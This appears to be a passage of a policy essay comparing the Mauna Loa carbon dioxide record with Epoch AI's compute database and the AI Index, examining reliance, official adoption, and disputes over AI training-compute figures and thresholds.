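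Scripps doesn't take orders from NOAA, and its scientists can speak more freely than federal employees. Morgan and Keeling publicly accused the administration of "stabbing the agency through the heart" while their colleagues at NOAA wondered each day whether they would still have jobs. But a government can stop a record far more easily than it can falsify one. Although the two programs take separate readings, both depend on federal money, so one government could end both long records at Mauna Loa. Other countries mostly measure only their own regions.

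No government owns Epoch AI or the AI Index, so no president can appoint their directors or cancel their press releases. Epoch AI does work for governments, including the British science ministry and the European Union's AI Office, and it sometimes keeps this work private when the subject is sensitive. The AI Office helps enforce the EU's rules on AI companies, several of which are also Epoch AI's clients. Epoch AI may tell a government how many developers a proposed compute threshold would cover, but it doesn't recommend one.

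Epoch AI is freer than NOAA from political control, but its figures would be easier to suppress. When NOAA did not issue a press release, Scripps could still announce its own reading of the same air that morning. If a donor, client or government persuaded Epoch AI to hold back an update on training compute, readers would have no parallel record and might not learn that the update existed.

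## Who relies on the numbers

A monitor can publish whatever it likes, but other people decide whether to rely on it. Four signs of reliance are visible from outside:

- Other researchers build on the number without recomputing it.
- Official bodies adopt it.
- Opponents argue about what the number means and accept its value.
- The record outlasts its founder.

A record with all four signs could still be wrong, because people can rely on bad numbers. Most experts trusted the chemical measurements of carbon dioxide that Keeling's work replaced.

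### From Mauna Loa to the Supreme Court

Keeling published his first evidence of the rise in carbon dioxide in 1960. The first official use of it came in 1965, when he and four others drew on his measurements to write the carbon dioxide appendix to the President's Science Advisory Committee's report on pollution.

According to the Scripps CO2 Program, the curve began to draw serious attention in the early 1970s, when it helped launch research into how rising carbon dioxide would affect the climate. The geochemist Wallace Broecker used the readings in a forecast of global warming that *Science* published in 1975. In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney took the rise as given and estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause about 3 degrees Celsius of warming, give or take 1.5.

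In 1972 the United Nations environment conference in Stockholm recommended about ten baseline stations far from pollution and at least 100 regional ones, coordinated by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). The WMO has called its network Global Atmosphere Watch since 1989. Its first greenhouse gas bulletin, in 2006, reported a world average carbon dioxide level of 377.1 ppm for 2004.

The WMO and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. The panel's first report, in 1990, gave the carbon dioxide level as 353 ppm, about a quarter higher than before industrialization. The 2013 report's summary for policymakers plots the readings from Mauna Loa and the South Pole since 1958. Government delegates approved that summary line by line, so Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters also accepted the chart.

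In 2007 the US Supreme Court decided *Massachusetts v. EPA*, a case about whether the Environmental Protection Agency could regulate carbon dioxide from cars. The majority opinion cites a reading of 316 ppm at Mauna Loa for 1959. Four justices dissented, mainly over the states' right to sue and the meaning of the Clean Air Act, but none of them questioned the readings.

### What opponents of climate policy do with the readings

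In 1982 Exxon, which later spent years opposing limits on emissions, prepared a primer for its managers that put the level of carbon dioxide at about 340 ppm, up 8% in 25 years. In May 2013, as Mauna Loa approached 400 ppm, the physicist William Happer and the former astronaut Harrison Schmitt argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that more carbon dioxide would be good for crops. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a review by five scientists who think most of their colleagues exaggerate the dangers of warming. They accept that carbon dioxide is rising and that it warms the climate, and add that it helps plants grow. The administration that runs the department has also asked Congress to close NOAA's research office.

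Some critics have challenged the data itself. Ernst-Georg Beck, a German biology teacher, collected old chemical measurements and argued in the journal *Energy & Environment* in 2007 that carbon dioxide had been above 400 ppm in the 1940s. If he was right, today's level would be nothing special. Ralph Keeling replied in the same journal that year. Many of the old samples came from places where local sources affect the air, and Beck's averages implied a global rise from 310 to 420 ppm between 1920 and 1945. One ppm throughout the atmosphere contains about 2.12 billion tons of carbon, so such a rise would have required:

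110 ppm × 2.12 billion tons per ppm = 233 billion tons of carbon

That is more than a third of the carbon in all the world's land plants. Something would also have had to remove nearly all of it before Keeling's first reading of 313 ppm in 1958. Even Beck's challenge mostly concerned the years before the Mauna Loa record began.

### Researchers who build on Epoch AI's database

Much research on AI policy uses Epoch AI's database. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would exceed two legal thresholds, 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ FLOP in an American export rule of January 2025. They fitted their forecast to 296 models from Epoch AI's list of notable models, without re-estimating any model's compute. They expect, with 90% confidence, between 103 and 306 models above the lower threshold and between 45 and 148 above the higher one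 by the end of 2028.

They were more cautious about the trend. In Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023, the total compute used for training grew 6.3-fold a year. A separate analysis, based on the supply of AI chips and the share of them in use, had computing for AI growing 3.4-fold a year. Kumar and Manning gave the lower rate three times as much weight:

(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4 = 4.1

So they took Epoch AI's entries as they stood, but treated the growth in them as one estimate of two, and the less reliable one. (Their list of Epoch AI's criteria still has the old threshold of 1,000 citations, which suggests that Epoch AI raised it to 5,000 only after April 2025.)

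*AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of AI as an instrument of national power, also takes its history of training compute, training time and dataset size from the notable models. ICFG's *Advanced AI*, a think tank report with recommendations for the EU, lists its two most valuable sources as Epoch AI's work on compute trends and a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues on computing power and AI governance. These two sources largely share the same data on the growth of compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) reprints a chart of training compute from the Sastry paper and credits the underlying data to Epoch AI.

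### Official reports and laws

The closest thing AI has to the IPCC's reports is a series of expert reviews that the British government commissioned after its 2023 summit on AI safety. The first, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), reproduced Epoch AI's chart of training compute with permission. The 2026 edition takes several charts from Epoch AI, including those for training compute, benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue. It also states Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold annual growth in compute as fact, without the interval of fourfold to sixfold, and offers no competing estimate.

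People who know a number well can still make mistakes in using it. The 2026 edition gives possible growth by 2030 as 125-fold in its key points and roughly 3,000-fold in its main text. Fivefold annual growth gives 125-fold after three years and 3,125-fold after five, so the two figures probably have different starting years.

Adoption by experts also differs from adoption by governments. Independent experts decide the content of these reviews, and governments do not approve the wording. The 2026 edition criticizes the patchwork of tests and sources that policymakers must navigate.

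EU lawmakers went further by writing a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP into the AI Act, but they did not adopt Epoch AI's estimates. Developers count their own operations and notify the European Commission if a model exceeds the threshold. Two of Epoch AI's founders, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla, have influenced how the Commission thinks about that count. With two colleagues, they wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research center that shares its main title with the 2024 paper and examines how to measure and verify training compute. The European Commission (2025) says that the expert group behind this and five other studies informed its guidelines for developers, though the study carries a notice that it does not express the Commission's position.

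Keeling's role in 1965 was much the same. In both cases the people who kept the record helped explain it to officials, which is natural when few others understand the measurements. Epoch AI says it makes no policy recommendations, but the study makes several, such as using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. A disclaimer separates the authors' views from those of their organizations.

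The AI Index is widely read but has less influence on rules. Stanford HAI reports hundreds of academic citations and references by senior policymakers in the United States, Britain and the EU, and lists news stories that quote the Index, such as an Associated Press report on China's progress. A journalist who cites the Index this year can cite another source next year, whereas a laboratory that left the WMO's carbon dioxide scale could no longer compare its readings with those of other laboratories.

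### How Anthropic uses the ECI

Anthropic uses the method behind Epoch AI's capabilities index but produces its own numbers. It adapted Epoch AI's code, kept most of the roughly 300 models from Epoch AI's public data, and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, although the published scores for the same models are close.

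Kaplan's article of December 4 uses these scores as evidence that loss misses some gains in ability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists three versions of Claude Sonnet that had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The example is convincing only to readers who already accept the ECI as a fair measure of ability. Kaplan treats it as one, at least for this purpose, but proposes tracking several measures and does not suggest making the ECI a standard.

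A company that uses a method against a competitor's proposal is giving that method a strong endorsement. However, nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the internal tests behind its scores.

### Disputes over the values

Our World in Data relies on Epoch AI's estimates for the chart of training compute it publishes. Ritchie (2026), who works there, warns in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that these estimates can be off by a factor of 30, that the chart has no figure for half of the models, and that almost none of the leading models of the past year has even a rough estimate.

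Ritchie blames the companies for withholding the true figures, not Epoch AI, whose confidence bands already allow for errors of that size. She wants to know how much of AI's progress comes from more compute and how much from better know-how. If it comes mostly from compute, the time needed to build chip factories and power grids will limit its pace, but know-how could improve much faster. The database is too incomplete at the frontier to answer her question, a serious weakness in a record of AI progress.

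AI companies correct outside figures when it suits them, which oil companies could not do with NOAA's carbon dioxide measurements. Willison (2025) reproduces a note that the business professor Ethan Mollick added to an article after Anthropic contacted him. The company told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

Epoch AI has also had to repair one of its own tests. A news summary was headlined *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Some errors may be harmless, but a wrong stored answer makes a correct solution count as a failure. Scores from before and after the audit may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the model. It is good that the audit found the errors, as it was good that NOAA found its faulty software, but 42% is uncomfortably high for a test that news reports had cited for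 two years.

### Disputes over what to measure

More of the argument is about whether training compute is the right quantity, and even about what belongs in it. Reinforcement learning belongs to post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. Developers also use existing models to write training material, called synthetic data. Some counts include this work and others leave it out:

| Rule or proposal | What it counts |
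|---|---|
| Proposal in *Training Compute Thresholds* | Pre-training only |
| President Biden's executive order, no longer in force | Pre-training and post-training |
| Epoch AI's estimates | Pre-training and post-training, but not the making of synthetic data |
| EU AI Act | Also the making of synthetic data |
| Proposal by Erben and colleagues | All computing that directly contributes to updating a released model's parameters, with defined exclusions |

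Whether a count of training compute includes generating synthetic data can decide whether a law applies. For Microsoft's phi-4 model, synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. Suppose another model used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's count, plus a quarter of that amount for synthetic data. The total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold, while Epoch AI's figure would be below it and still correct by Epoch AI's definition. Carbon dioxide laboratories settled their equivalent question about what to count long ago, when they agreed to report carbon dioxide as a proportion of the molecules in dry air.

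Writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI itself argued in a joint article that training compute is becoming a worse guide to ability. They compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which they believe OpenAI made by training GPT-4o to reason. That training probably took less than 10% extra compute, and o1 also spent longer on each answer. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. The writers still consider compute useful for deciding which models to examine, because a company allocates most of it before training starts and an auditor can check it afterwards. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the Commission's guidelines similarly describe compute as the most suitable measure at present but an imperfect proxy.

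An index of ability has the same problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same change in temperature. This matters little for rankings, since a model that scores higher on many tests is probably more capable whatever the units, but it weakens claims that progress has doubled in speed, which depend on equal steps.

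A similar dispute concerns Epoch AI's estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient. In 2025 Gundlach and colleagues pointed out that some improvements save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so no single efficiency figure fits both. Anson Ho, a founder of Epoch AI and first author on the criticized paper, accepted most of the criticism.

### Disputes over the trend

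People can also agree on every score and disagree about the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses Anthropic's internal ECI scores for Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026. Anthropic divided the series at two different points and calculated the growth on each side:

| Where the series divides | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
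| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 times |

Choosing one model over the next more than doubles the apparent speedup. The higher figure depends on a rise of about 8 points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which is too short a period to establish a trend. A two-month rise in carbon dioxide would be even weaker evidence of a trend, because levels vary with the seasons, but the Keeling Curve has 68 years of data to compare it with.

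Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute set off an argument closer to those about carbon dioxide. backslashN accepted the ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP and worried about what it means for international agreements. A proposal called Plan A would let researchers publish better algorithms openly, on the assumption that only large, monitored computing clusters could use them dangerously. If developers can train some of the best models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, smaller clusters that nobody monitors may soon be enough. Nesov's reply concerned which models the statement covered, and he did not dispute the ceiling either. But the number came from a company, and Epoch AI's estimates played no part in the argument.

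### What an official AI monitor would add

A government could require companies to report what Epoch AI now has to guess, as the EU has begun to do. Developers above the threshold must notify the Commission, test their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training. Officials could check the reported compute by comparing a count based on hardware with one based on the model's size and data. Protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters would help reveal undeclared training runs. Werner (2025) reports in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* that the Commission's AI Office is also paying for outside technical help in assessing whether models comply with the Act.

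Reporting to a regulator does not by itself create a public record. Ritchie points out that companies already have to know their training compute for regulators, and a few officials can see figures that the public cannot. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it covers, while protecting trade secrets, but a list of models above a threshold does not provide a series of measurements.

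Britain's AI Security Institute is closer to a full monitor. It tests models itself, some before release, and in December 2025 it published its first report on trends in their capabilities. Its early access depends on agreements with developers, so it can't require a test as a regulator could.

Companies offer some figures voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of the company's AI research that AI now performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. No outsider could estimate these well. But the company chose the measures and could stop publishing them, and a rival could define the same terms differently. METR's assessors saw more of Anthropic's internal evidence but had to leave most of the best of it out of their report. An official monitor could set one definition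 of each term for every developer and have a legal right to publish the results.

NOAA is an official monitor, but it has had to fight for survival two years in a row. The Scripps CO2 Program concluded from its own history that a long record is no safer inside a government agency than at a university. In AI, for example, President Biden's October 2023 order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so a record that depended on the order would have lasted less than two years.

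This is a good reason not to replace Epoch AI with a government office, but a poor objection to having both. An official count of training compute would provide the parallel record that Epoch AI lacks, and could be used to check whether its estimates are too high. If a later government closed the office or altered its figures, Epoch AI's series would still be available for comparison.

### The four signs compared

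The Keeling Curve has now outlived Keeling by 21 years, while Sevilla still directs Epoch AI. Shoham no longer leads the AI Index.

| Sign | Carbon dioxide record | Epoch AI | AI Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers build on it without recomputing | Yes, since the 1970s | Yes for the database, less so for growth rates | Partly; its count of notable models is Epoch AI's |
| Official bodies adopt it | Yes, including the WMO and the IPCC | Partly; official expert reports use it, but the EU relies on developers' own counts | Policymakers cite it |
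| Opponents accept the value | Yes, with rare exceptions such as Beck | Partly; they dispute the compute of individual models and the choice of measure | Little sign either way |
| It outlasts its founder | Yes | Too early to tell | It has outlasted his leadership |
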